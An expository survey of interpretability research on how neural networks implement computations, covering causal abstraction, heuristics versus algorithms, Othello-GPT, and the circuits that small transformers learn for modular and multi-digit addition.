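Early philosophical accounts of implementation required only a mapping under which the states of a physical system follow the steps of a computation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) recounts how Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that this makes implementation trivial. Suppose a program passes through states A, B, A and C. A rock warming in the sun passes through four different states. If we call the first and third "A", the second "B" and the fourth "C", the rock has run the program by this standard.

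David Chalmers replied that the states of a computation have several components, and that each component needs its own part of the physical system. These parts must also affect one another as the components do, including in situations that never arise. The rock fails because our labels only describe what happened. We can't use them to change one component of the rock's state and get the result the program would give.

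Causal abstraction includes Chalmers's demands, but it can still become trivial if the mapping may be as complicated as we like. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that any algorithm for a task then matches any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, even if the list never ends.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
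- Every layer has some setting of its activations that leads to each possible output.
- The network is large enough, and its layers are in a suitable order, to fit the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly speaking, the activations still contain everything about the input, so a complicated enough mapping can do the computation itself, by calculating the algorithm's output after a swap and setting the activations so that the network produces the same output.

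Sutter, Minder and colleagues also trained such mappings. They used test sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm had one variable, which recorded the order in which the two names appeared. With a flexible non-linear mapping, they reached 100% IIA on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. But in the task with four items, an algorithm that copies the first item stayed at about 50% IIA under every mapping they tried, probably because even the most flexible mapping was too small.

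Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and keep the broad definition of implementation. They argue that a mapping that matches an algorithm may still explain very little, and that a good explanation should help predict what a system does in new cases. Suppose a child can look at a pair of shapes and a pair of faces and judge whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or neither does. If the child does this by comparing the items in each pair and then comparing the results, we can expect the child to succeed with arrows too, provided the child can tell "up" from "down". A mapping fitted separately to shapes and faces doesn't support that prediction. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite work by Huang and others in which variables located with simple mappings helped predict how a model behaved on altered versions of a task.

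### Restrictions on the mapping and what they cost

Researchers most often respond by allowing only linear mappings, such as rotations. In the experiment with Juana and Kristi, the IIA of linear mappings rose roughly as the model learned the task, as we would hope from a measure of what the model has learned. But a linear mapping will miss a variable that the network stores nonlinearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe small networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, that record a symbol's position by the size of an activation pattern and its identity by the pattern's direction. Sutter, Minder and colleagues also found no principled way to decide how complicated a mapping should be.

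Linear mappings can also find variables that the network does not use. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a normal English model with an extra neuron that records whether the subject of the sentence is a man or a woman. Nothing in the model reads this neuron. Another direction in the same layer controls whether the next verb is "is" or "are".

A swap can go wrong, as the following example shows. The gender neuron is −2 for "man" and 2 for "woman", and the verb signal is −1 for "is" and 1 for "are". "The man next to the counter" therefore gives (−2, −1), and "The woman next to the counter" gives (2, −1). Apart from a scaling factor, a 45-degree rotation replaces the two numbers with their sum and their difference, the verb signal minus the gender neuron. The man's sum is −3 and his difference is 1, while the woman's sum is 1. If we copy the woman's sum into the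 man's run and leave the difference at 1, the gender neuron becomes 0 and the verb signal becomes 1. The verb changes to "are", wrongly suggesting that the model chooses verbs by gender.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues call this a parasite feature, because it combines a signal that has no effect on the model's output with one that does. They found such features in real models by using distributed alignment search with linear mappings on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. High IIA under a simple mapping is therefore not enough to show that a network uses a variable.

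A further safeguard is to test the mapping on inputs unlike those used to find it. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues fitted their flexible mapping on one set of names and tested it on another, its IIA was low, so the apparent algorithm did not carry over. This test covers only the kind of novelty that researchers choose to hold out, so a mapping that works for new names may still fail on longer sentences.

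Researchers can also limit the claim to particular inputs. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) defines causal abstraction relative to a stated set of input pairs, and *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats faithfulness as relative to a distribution of data. This makes the claim precise and testable, but even a perfect result covers only the stated inputs. To extend the claim to other inputs, researchers need a further reason to think that the same mechanism will operate there.

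### Several algorithms for one network

More than one explanation may satisfy even strict rules. For example, a network could compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained an XOR network with two hidden layers of three neurons, small enough for an extensive search.

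Researchers found 85 circuits in a network that each computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. On average, each circuit's neurons could be consistently interpreted as logical operations in about 536 ways. When the researchers started from two candidate algorithms and looked for matching parts of the network, both algorithms fitted, with 159 perfect mappings in total. When they repeated the search with other logical functions and network sizes, fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid mapping. Larger networks had more explanations, and networks that had to compute several functions at once had fewer.

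Gauderis and colleagues propose choosing the most concise of the faithful explanations. Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity is enough to choose between explanations, and ask whether we should reject an entirely different explanation because it needs one more neuron. In their experiments, no measure of simplicity narrowed the candidates to one explanation. They also consider the practical view that an explanation need not be unique as long as it helps us predict or control the network.

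For the purpose of trust, the practical view seems right, provided that when several explanations fit our experimental results, we check whether they predict the same behaviour on the inputs we care about. The two ways of computing XOR give the same answer for every input, so we can rely on the network without knowing which one it uses. That would not be safe with the counting and nesting rules for brackets, because they disagree on "))((".

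Two networks with the same scores can also work differently inside. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 small networks that tracked, with 100% accuracy, whether a sequence had contained an odd or even number of 1s. The researchers looked for the smallest set of neurons in each network that carried this information. A set qualified if swapping the information it carried gave the predicted answer more than 90% of the time. The smallest set had two neurons in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. A circuit found in one network is therefore weak evidence about another, even if both were trained the same way.

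### Kripke's "quus"

The philosopher Saul Kripke raised a more general problem in 1982. He defined an operation called "quus", which gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. So 68 quus 57 is 5, rather than 125. Someone who has never added a number as large as 57 has given only answers that fit both operations. Kripke asked what makes it true that this person meant plus rather than quus.

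We only need to know what a network will answer when the numbers reach 57, not what it means by "+". We can't work that out from its past answers, and more tests with small numbers won't help. *Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following*, an essay that applies Kripke's problem to language models, points out that in practice we accept less than a philosophical guarantee. We give children exams and ask them to show their work, and we test computer chips before using them. The essay argues that a language model's written steps probably can't serve the same purpose, because they are just more output, and suggests examining the mechanism instead.

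Interchange interventions improve on exams, but they can still miss an exception that the chosen inputs don't trigger. A network that computed quus would need a component that responds to numbers of 57 or more. If every base and source contains only smaller numbers, the swapped activations also come only from smaller numbers, and this component may never become active. The IIA for ordinary addition could then be 100%. To find the exception, a researcher would have to use larger numbers or work out from the weights what the component does.

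He and colleagues give an exact formula for the limit. Let D* be the average information per trial, in a given kind of experiment, that separates the network's actual mechanism from the nearest mechanism that would make a claim about it false. If D* is zero, no amount of data from that kind of experiment can establish the claim. This happens when an experimenter sees only the answers to sums of numbers below 57, because plus and quus give the same answers there. If D* is positive, a procedure that is sure to confirm a true claim needs on average at least log(1/α)/D* trials, where α is the accepted risk of confirming a false one. With a risk of 5% and a D* of 0.01, that is about 300 trials.

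The formula also shows that finite experiments can settle many narrower questions. He and colleagues tested 223 claims about mechanisms in language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters and confirmed 220 of them.

### Grading the evidence

Since a probe, a swap or a failed search can each mislead, Cao and Wang (2026), in *A Bounded Evaluation Protocol for Representational Systematicity*, combine them under rules fixed in advance. Their protocol, BOUNDED-RS, takes a systematic behaviour and a proposed explanation of it, and returns one of four verdicts:

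| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Unsupported | The tests did not support the proposed representation or its use |
| Present-only | Researchers can read the representation from the activations, but the evidence that the network uses it is insufficient |
| Causal-use | The representation is present, and changing it affects the output as predicted, beyond what control interventions do |
| Undetermined | The evidence is incomplete, conflicting or too close to call |

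For the third verdict, the altered activations must also resemble ones the network produces naturally, and the effects must appear on the sentences where the explanation predicts them. These checks are meant to rule out swaps that work through unintended pathways in the network.

Cao and Wang built 96 matched sets of seven sentences each. The sentences in a set differ in controlled ways, for example by replacing the person who acts or swapping that person with the one acted on. They trained T5 models, a family of Google language models, to turn such sentences into logical formulas, using 64 sets for training and 32 for testing. The training sentences included passives and relative clauses but never combined them, as part of the test did. The main model, a small version of T5, got every test sentence right.

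They then tested two explanations of this success. The first was that the model keeps track of who fills which role, much as in Smolensky's proposal. Its verdict was Causal-use. The second was that the model relies on more diffuse geometric patterns in its activations. None of the 36 candidate patterns passed, so the verdict was Unsupported. Both verdicts held in five training runs and in a larger T5 model.

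Cao and Wang tested the protocol on 41 cases in which they already knew whether the network used the representation. The network did not use it in 34 of them. Treating a readable representation as proof of use would have given a false verdict of Causal-use in 13 of these 34. Interventions without the extra checks gave 7 false verdicts, and the full protocol gave 1. The full protocol also correctly identified all 7 cases of real use, and it gave no verdict in 6 of the 41 cases.

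The protocol was much less reliable at recognizing representations that are present but unused. In separate control tests, it identified only one of two such cases for the first explanation and one of three for the second. All the sentences came from templates, and Cao and Wang have not tried the protocol on large language models. It can be used to evaluate only explanations someone proposes, so it would miss a shortcut nobody had thought of.

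## What a heuristic is, and when several together are as good as an algorithm

Experiments may show that a network follows a certain rule, but the rule may be a heuristic, which is right only on some inputs, and we then need to know which ones. Several heuristics together can be exact over a wide range of inputs, and sometimes we can calculate where that range ends.

### Where a rule holds

Let f(x) be the right answer to input x, and let r(x) be the set of answers that a rule favours for x. The set may contain one answer, several, or none if the rule doesn't apply. The rule holds on x if r(x) includes f(x). Suppose a network has to answer every input in a class A. A rule that holds only on a smaller class D is a heuristic for A. For example, "if both numbers are even, favour even answers" is a heuristic for addition, because it favours no answers when either number is odd.

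Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found neurons in language models that work like such rules. One responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the answers in that range. For 226 − 68, it raises the score of the right answer, 158, along with the scores of all the wrong answers in the range. A bag of heuristics adds up the scores from many rules and gives the answer with the highest total. Adding a rule for answers ending in 8 would leave 158, 168 and 178 in the lead, and adding another for answers from 140 to 160 would put 158 in front. The rules have to exclude different wrong answers, since a second copy of the first rule would not separate 158 from 168.

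A memorized item, such as "36 + 59 = 95", covers a single input, whereas a heuristic also applies to inputs that were not in the training data. A heuristic also differs from an approximation, which we judge by the size of its errors. A method that estimates sums may be slightly wrong on every input but never far off. Someone who adds in columns but occasionally writes down a wrong digit is using a rule that is right for all numbers. The mistakes come from carrying out the rule, and they could happen on any sum.

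### Adding with an estimate and a last digit

Suppose a network has two rules for addition. One estimates the sum, and the other gives its last digit exactly. For 36 + 59, the estimate is 92 and the last digit is 5. The network picks the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92, so it answers 95, which is correct.

This method always works if the estimate is off by less than 5. Let s be the true sum and e the estimate, so that |e − s| < 5. Any other number t with the same last digit is at least 10 away from s, so its distance from e is at least |t − s| − |e − s|, which is more than 10 − 5 = 5. Since s is less than 5 from e, it is the closest candidate. If the estimate is off by exactly 5, two candidates tie.

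Weaker rules can combine to give the last digit. If we know only that the sum is odd, the candidates are 2 apart and the estimate must be within 1 of the truth, while if we know only that it is a multiple of 5, they are 5 apart and the estimate must be within 2.5. An odd multiple of 5 must end in 5, so with both facts the candidates are 10 apart and the estimate can be off by almost 5.

If a network's estimates can be off by up to 3% of the sum, the method is certain to work only for whole-number sums up to 166, where the error is always less than 5. The last column of the table assumes that all errors within the 3% range are equally likely.

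| True sum | Largest error in the estimate | Possible answers | Chance of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 100 | 100% |
| 160 | 4.8 | 160 | 100% |
| 400 | 12 | 390, 400, 410 | 42% |
| 1,000 | 30 | 970, 980 and so on up to 1,030 | 17% |

The same two rules are therefore exact on small sums and unreliable on large ones. They always get the last digit right, so every wrong answer is off by a multiple of ten. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found this pattern in all the wrong sums from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and in most of those from three other models. A slip in column addition can produce the same kind of error if it happens outside the units column, so the pattern fits the two rules but doesn't prove that a model uses them.

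A rule that gave the last two digits exactly would put the candidates 100 apart and extend the guarantee to sums of up to 1,666. Each further digit would multiply the range by ten. But as long as the estimate's error grows with the sum, the guarantee will have a limit for any fixed number of digits.

### When a correct procedure misfires

Column addition has no such limit, but each step may go wrong. If each of n steps fails independently with probability p, and the answer is right only when every step is, the chance of a right answer is (1 − p)^n. Adding two 50-digit numbers takes 50 column steps, so with p = 0.01 the answer is right about 61% of the time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that at this error rate the chance of a right answer falls below one half at 69 steps.

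Combining the estimate with the last digit would almost never give the right sum of two 50-digit numbers, because a 3% error would be far larger than 5. On two-digit numbers, however, the faulty column method is right only 98% of the time, while the two rules are always right for sums up to 166. A test made up of small sums would therefore favour the two rules, even though they fail on large sums.

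Repeating a question can help distinguish the two kinds of failure. If a step fails at random, a second attempt will often succeed, and a majority vote over several attempts will be more accurate than a single attempt. If the estimate is always too low for a particular sum, every attempt will give the same wrong answer.

The formula is only a starting point for real models. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave language models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Most models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But without written reasoning, even the best, Qwen3-32B, got less than half of its runs entirely right after 15 turns, partly because errors led to more errors. When the researchers inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns, accuracy on later turns fell. Models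 trained to reason in writing before answering did not show this effect.

Accuracy can also stay higher than the formula predicts. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that only about 5 to 10% of the tokens in a long text depend on distant context and that the rest become easier to predict as the text goes on. If 50 of 1,000 tokens each have a 1% chance of error and the others almost none, the chance of a fully correct text is again about 61%. If all 1,000 had a 1% chance of error, it would be about 0.004%.

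*A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) traces failures on long, repetitive tasks to small inaccuracies in attention that add up until they cross a threshold. Its formula has two adjustable numbers, one for the noise and one for how many wrong tokens are plausible, and closely matched the accuracy of three models on a variety of tasks, though not on all of them. On this account, a model can have the right procedure and still fail at long sums.

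This blurs the line between a heuristic and an algorithm carried out inaccurately. If a network always picks its highest-scoring token, the same input always produces the same inaccuracies. The procedure it follows then fails on a fixed set of inputs, which makes it a heuristic by the definition above. In practice, it matters more whether we can describe those inputs in advance. We can for the estimate and last digit, but for accumulated noise we may be able to give only an error rate.

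### A complete table

A table of all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99 gives the correct answer for every pair in that range. Looking up an answer is a fixed procedure that works for every input in a stated class, so the table counts as an algorithm for that class, although it has no entry for 100 + 1.

A reader's comment on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 research report, relates this problem to the theory of circuits. In that theory, a circuit is a fixed arrangement of simple logical operations that accepts inputs of only one length, so handling every length takes a family of circuits. If nothing connects the circuits, each could have its answers built in, and the family could even solve problems that no computer program can. Theorists therefore call a family uniform only if a single program can generate all its circuits. On this view, an algorithm is a short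 description that produces the right circuit for every length.

The comment adds that a circuit can look like many unrelated local rules even when a short program generated it. Finding many small rules inside a network therefore does not prove that the network lacks an algorithm.

### The Othello model

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. A move is legal if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and one the player already has. The trapped discs then change owner. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced Othello-GPT, a transformer that learned from lists of moves to predict legal ones. Its top choice was illegal about 0.01% of the time. Probes could read the state of the board from its activations, and editing the activations to represent a different board changed its moves to fit that board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in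 *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, found that seven other language models trained on the game also learned the board layout.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) treats the original findings as evidence that the model keeps track of the board and doesn't just exploit surface statistics. But a network could keep track of the board with either an algorithm or a bag of heuristics. The best guess in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* is that the model uses many independent rules, each for a small part of the board. One rule is that if a player has just moved to A4 and the next two squares in the row are occupied, the three squares beside A4 probably belong to that player. This rule also fires in some positions where it is wrong, and later layers then have to correct the result.

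The step from the board to the legal moves looks more exact. There are 1,036 lines of discs that can make a move legal, and neurons in three of the layers detected about three quarters of these patterns almost perfectly. A complete set of such detectors would identify the legal moves correctly in every position on an 8×8 board. The rule of the game is short but generates all 1,036 patterns, and it would generate more for a 10×10 board. The network has only the detectors it learned, so it would have none for the new squares.

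Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, looked for short logical rules that describe individual neurons and found good ones for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer. When they removed the neurons for one pattern, the model's prediction of a move weakened much more if that pattern made the move legal than if another pattern did. But the model seldom stopped predicting the move altogether, so other parts of the network must also contribute.

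The model may have learned local rules partly because it has only eight layers, while replaying a game to find the state of the board can take 60 steps in sequence. Rules that work in parallel get around this limit, but they lead to an occasional illegal move that a simple Othello program would never make.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on simulated orbits from 10 million solar systems. Its forecasts for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. They then trained the model further to predict the force on each planet. According to Newton, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun and r is the distance between them.

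The researchers searched for formulas that matched the model's force predictions in five samples of solar systems. They found five different formulas, none close to Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which does not depend on distance. When they gave a comparison model the masses, positions and velocities directly, the same search recovered the correct law.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it had separate heuristics for separate tasks. Their evidence is indirect, because the test measures how the model adapts to a new task, not how it originally predicted positions. When the predictions are poor, a formula search may also find a different formula for each sample, even if one complicated function produced them all.

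Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame part of the failure on how the model received its data. Each coordinate was one of 7,000 separate tokens, so the model had to learn from scratch which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues instead gave transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training. When a model was given 100 positions at a time, probes could read the shape of the planet's elliptical orbit almost perfectly but the force less well, and the reverse was true when it was given only two. Models given more positions made better long-range forecasts.

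Probe results like these don't prove that the models used the information the researchers could read from them. But suppose a model does fit an ellipse to a planet's past positions and continue along it. Johannes Kepler discovered that a single planet orbiting a sun follows an ellipse, so the method is exact in that case. It would fail for two heavy planets that pull each other off course, which neither team's training data included. The method is therefore an algorithm for undisturbed orbits and a heuristic for motion under gravity in general.

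### Is the difference one of kind or degree?

Description length is a natural way to separate algorithms from bags of heuristics. A table for adding two numbers below N needs N² entries, which is 10,000 for N = 100 and a million for N = 1,000. Column addition needs the 100 sums of two single digits and an instruction for carrying, however long the numbers are.

A method with a short description can still give wrong answers, however. The estimate-and-last-digit method takes two sentences to describe, and Kripke's "quus" takes hardly more words than addition. A long description can also be correct, as the full list of Othello patterns is for an 8×8 board. How the description grows with the size of the inputs is more informative than its length. If every larger class of inputs requires new rules, a network with a fixed number of weights will eventually run out of room for them.

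The difference between an algorithm and a heuristic is one of kind when the class of inputs is unbounded, because a method either works on every input or fails on some. It becomes a difference of degree when the class is bounded, because adding rules to a bag of heuristics can extend the range on which it is exact. Once that range covers the whole class, the bag is as reliable as an algorithm. Real networks accept inputs only up to some maximum length, so in practice the class is always bounded.

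To trust a network on a new input, we therefore need to know whether the input is in the range where its mechanism is exact. If we add by combining the last digit with an estimate that is off by up to 3%, we can work out from these rules alone that 70 + 80 is inside the range and 700 + 800 is outside it. Nobody has yet worked out this range for the Othello model or the orbit transformer, because researchers know only some of the rules these networks use.

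## Arithmetic in small models: cases where a network does learn an algorithm

The clearest examples of networks that learned an exact procedure come from small transformers trained only on arithmetic. Many of them learned modular addition, adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number, the modulus. On a 12-hour clock, for example, three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113 and worked out from its weights and activations how it does the addition.

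### Adding with sines and cosines

The network places the numbers around a circle and represents each one by the cosine and sine of its angle. With 12 numbers, neighbours are 30° apart, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. To add two angles x and y, the network uses two identities from trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x · cos y + cos x · sin y

The cosines of 300° and 90° are 0.5 and 0, and the sines are −0.87 and 1. The identities therefore give a cosine of 0.87 and a sine of 0.5 for the sum. These are the cosine and sine of 30°, the position of 1.

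The network then gives each possible answer a score of cos(x + y − z), where z is the angle of that answer. The right answer scores 1, because the difference is zero. In the example, 0 and 2 score 0.87, and 7, on the opposite side of the circle, scores −1.

With 113 numbers on one circle, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998, a gap too small to be reliable. Nanda's network avoids this by adding up the scores from five circles. On circle k, each number is k/113 of a turn from the next, so neighbouring numbers can be far apart. The network uses k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

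To test this account, Nanda and colleagues replaced 433 of the network's 512 MLP neurons with the formulas they were supposed to follow, and accuracy stayed the same. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output made the loss much worse, while removing everything except the five reduced the loss by 70%. They did not explain how the MLP computes the sums, which *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) aimed to explain with a formal proof.

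### Grokking

The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the rest, so at first it had mostly memorized answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late jump from memorizing to generalizing "grokking".

Once they knew the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues looked for the algorithm in saved copies of the network from earlier in training. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorized the training examples and did not use these frequencies. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, it gradually came to rely on the circle method for the training examples, while the test loss stayed flat. The memorized answers faded and the test score jumped only after that. A test at 9,000 passes would have suggested that the network had learned nothing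 general, although it had already learned most of the algorithm.

The change depended on weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights during training. The circle method needs smaller weights than memorization does, so weight decay favours it. Without weight decay or a similar penalty, the networks did not grok.

Networks trained on modular multiplication at first seemed to use a messier method, because earlier analyses found them using all the frequencies at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this result to how the networks were analyzed. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Multiplying the numbers therefore means adding their exponents, and when the numbers are arranged by exponent, the network uses only a few frequencies. An algorithm can thus look disorganized if researchers describe the network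 in the wrong terms. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found a mechanism similar to the circle method in an image generator, so the method is not limited to transformers that read symbols.

### Clocks and pizzas

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this method the clock and argued that some networks add differently. The clock has to multiply values from the two inputs, which attention can do. When Zhong and colleagues held the attention weights constant, the network seemed to average the two points on the circle instead.

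For 10 and 3, the midpoint of (0.5, −0.87) and (0, 1) is about (0.25, 0.07), which is at an angle of 15°, half the answer's angle of 30°. All pairs with the same answer have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can find the answer by checking which line a midpoint is closest to. Zhong and colleagues called this the pizza method because the lines cut the disc into slices.

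The pizza method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the exact centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the answers are 8 and 10. In the formula, the clock's score is multiplied by |cos((x − y)/2)|, which is zero for opposite points. Zhong's networks added modulo 59, where no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs are still hard. The pizza network got 32.8% of all sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three, while a network with ordinary attention got 100% with three. The pizza method with one circle is therefore a heuristic, and adding circles improves it because different circles have trouble with different pairs.

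Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) later disputed that there are two methods. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, they compared hundreds of trained networks and also examined models that Zhong and colleagues had published. They found that the first-layer neurons of the supposed clock networks showed the same disc of midpoints as those of the pizza networks. They concluded that the pure clock is possible in theory but does not arise in ordinary training.

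McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, use the Chinese remainder theorem to describe what the networks have in common. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. Each frequency in a network similarly narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and the right answer is the one that fits all the groups. The groups are only approximate, so the method also works for prime moduli such as 59 and 113, which have no smaller factors. The number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

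Whether we count one algorithm or two depends on how much detail we include. As with the two ways of computing XOR, we don't need to settle this to know an intact network's answers. The details matter if someone compresses or damages the network, because under the pizza account, nearly opposite pairs should fail first.

### Carrying through many digits

Nanda's network has a separate symbol for each of its 113 numbers, but ordinary addition needs digits and carries. Transformers usually write the leftmost digit of an answer first, even though it may depend on the rightmost digits of the numbers being added. In *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) studied how small transformers deal with this.

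An earlier one-layer model was right about 99% of the time but failed when a carry had to pass through two or more digits. For 555 + 446 it wrote 0901 instead of 1001:

| Column | Sum of its two digits | Does it produce a carry by itself? | Does it produce a carry in the full sum? | Correct digit | One-layer model's digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands | 0 | no | no | 1 | 0 |
| Hundreds | 9 | uncertain | yes | 0 | 9 |
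| Tens | 9 | uncertain | yes | 0 | 0 |
| Units | 11 | yes | yes | 1 | 1 |

We get the wrong answer if each column counts a carry only when the two digits immediately to its right add up to 10 or more. The better models also mark a column as uncertain if its digits add up to 9. An uncertain column carries only if the column to its right does, and that column may also be uncertain. The units column is never uncertain, because nothing carries into it. The models handle borrowing in subtraction similarly, marking a column as uncertain if its two digits are equal. If the answer is negative, the model uses the digits of the reversed subtraction.

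Long chains of carries are rare in random sums, and the longest occur in about three of every 10,000 ten-digit sums. Quirke and colleagues therefore adjusted 60% of the training examples to include more hard cases. This was not enough to fix the one-layer model, which also needed a second layer.

They trained 46 models on problems with 5 to 15 digits and tested each on a million questions. Of these models, 29 made fewer than ten errors, and many of the addition models made none. A model with no errors in a million questions could still have a true error rate of up to 3.7 per million, at 95% confidence. For five-digit addition, that could mean 37,000 errors among the 10 billion possible questions.

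The researchers therefore also examined the models' internals. An automated search found all the parts of the procedure, in a workable order, in all 27 accurate models that could add. Different models used different attention heads for the same part. In four models, the researchers swapped activations to change only the carry that decided a particular digit. That digit changed as predicted, and control swaps had no such effect.

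In one five-digit model, the researchers kept 48 of 152 components and replaced the activations of the others with averages. The model retained 94% of its accuracy, but it retained none when they kept 48 random components instead. In a harsher version of the test, it retained 62%. The identified circuit clearly accounts for most of the model's accuracy, but it is too incomplete to explain how the full model exceeds 99.999%. The procedure is exact on paper, but the evidence that the network follows it on every input comes from samples.

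### Reusing the circuit in a larger model

Quirke and colleagues then copied the weights of accurate addition models into larger models and trained these on 80% subtraction and 20% addition. Most of the larger models soon did both well. In one of them, 42 of the 48 copied components contributed to addition, 40 to subtraction with a positive answer and 29 to subtraction with a negative answer. Many of them contributed to all three. Models trained on both operations from the start also used many of the same components for both.

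When the researchers kept resetting the copied parts to their original values, accuracy fell, so the larger model was not using the old circuit as a fixed module. Further training could also damage the copied circuit. One 11-digit model that started with a copied addition circuit got more than 1% of additions wrong after training. A circuit therefore needs to be checked again after any further training.

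In the larger models, removing components one at a time failed to identify some that mattered. In a six-digit model, the mapped components alone preserved only about half the accuracy on subtractions with a positive answer. The missing parts were attention heads that could do one another's work, so removing any one of them had shown no effect. Restoring about ten of them brought accuracy back to at least 94% of normal. Quirke and colleagues also report that the model uses a heuristic alongside the algorithm. If the first number starts with 8 or 9, the model leans towards a positive answer before it has received the second number.

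### Learning the parts in order

A calculation with several parts is easier to trust if the network learns each part once and reuses it. Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, tested for this reuse in a two-layer transformer on problems such as "c = 1, b = 17, a = 42, b + 19 = ?", again modulo 59. They withheld about 30% of the number pairs from training in every form, so if 1 + 3 was withheld, c + 3 with c = 1 was too. During training, they also kept certain variables out of one of the two positions in the sum.

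The final model solved 99.4% of problems with withheld pairs and 99.6% of those with variables in new positions. The second result meets Hadley's standard for strong systematicity. The researchers found that attention finds the number assigned to each variable and passes it to the same MLP that adds plain numbers, which explains the result. Tested alone, this MLP got 99.94% of all pairs right.

The model learned addition first, then how to look up variables, and only much later how to handle the withheld positions. Before that last phase, it failed completely on one variable, b, in a position where b had never appeared in training. A second training run had the same problem with a different variable. Aizawa warned of this sort of exception in objecting, since the model had learned the parts but could not yet use them together in that position.

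In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to add four numbers of up to three digits. People start with the units when they add, but the models learned the thousands digit of the answer first and the units last, even when they had to write the units first. Larger models and a pretrained one showed the same pattern, and training on written intermediate steps did not produce the human order.

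The likely reason is that the training data make the highest digit easiest to predict. A number in the 900s makes a large total more likely, but when the digits are random, no single digit in the question gives any information about the total's units digit. Lower digits become easier to learn once the network can predict the higher digits and the carries into those higher digits. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the thousands digit in the training answers with a random one, the models never learned the lower digits.

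A model that works in an unusual order can still be accurate, since Quirke's accurate models also work from left to right. But the order can cause errors when partly learned skills conflict. In a sorting task, Zhao's models learned to compare several digit positions at once and sometimes combined parts of different numbers, which could turn 6589 and 6682 into 6582 and 6689. Such errors appeared in 6.6% of cases when two digit positions favoured opposite orders and in 3.6% when they agreed. Because these experiments measured only outputs, they don't show which circuits were responsible.

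### What can be guaranteed

Each of these algorithms works only on a bounded class of inputs. The network that adds modulo 113 has no symbol for 113 or any larger number, and its circles are tied to that modulus, so it can't add modulo 114. It has so few possible inputs that we can test every pair without understanding the mechanism. Its advantage over a complete table is that it was trained on only 30% of the answers and computes the other 70%.

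Quirke's circuits depend on particular digit positions, so a six-digit model has no components for a seventh digit, although the pencil-and-paper method works for any length. Within the fixed length, knowing the mechanism could greatly reduce the testing needed. There are 10²⁰ pairs of ten-digit numbers, far too many to test, but if we could prove that a network treats each column separately and passes on only the correct carry, we would need to check only 2,000 cases (100 digit pairs in each of ten columns, with and without an incoming carry).

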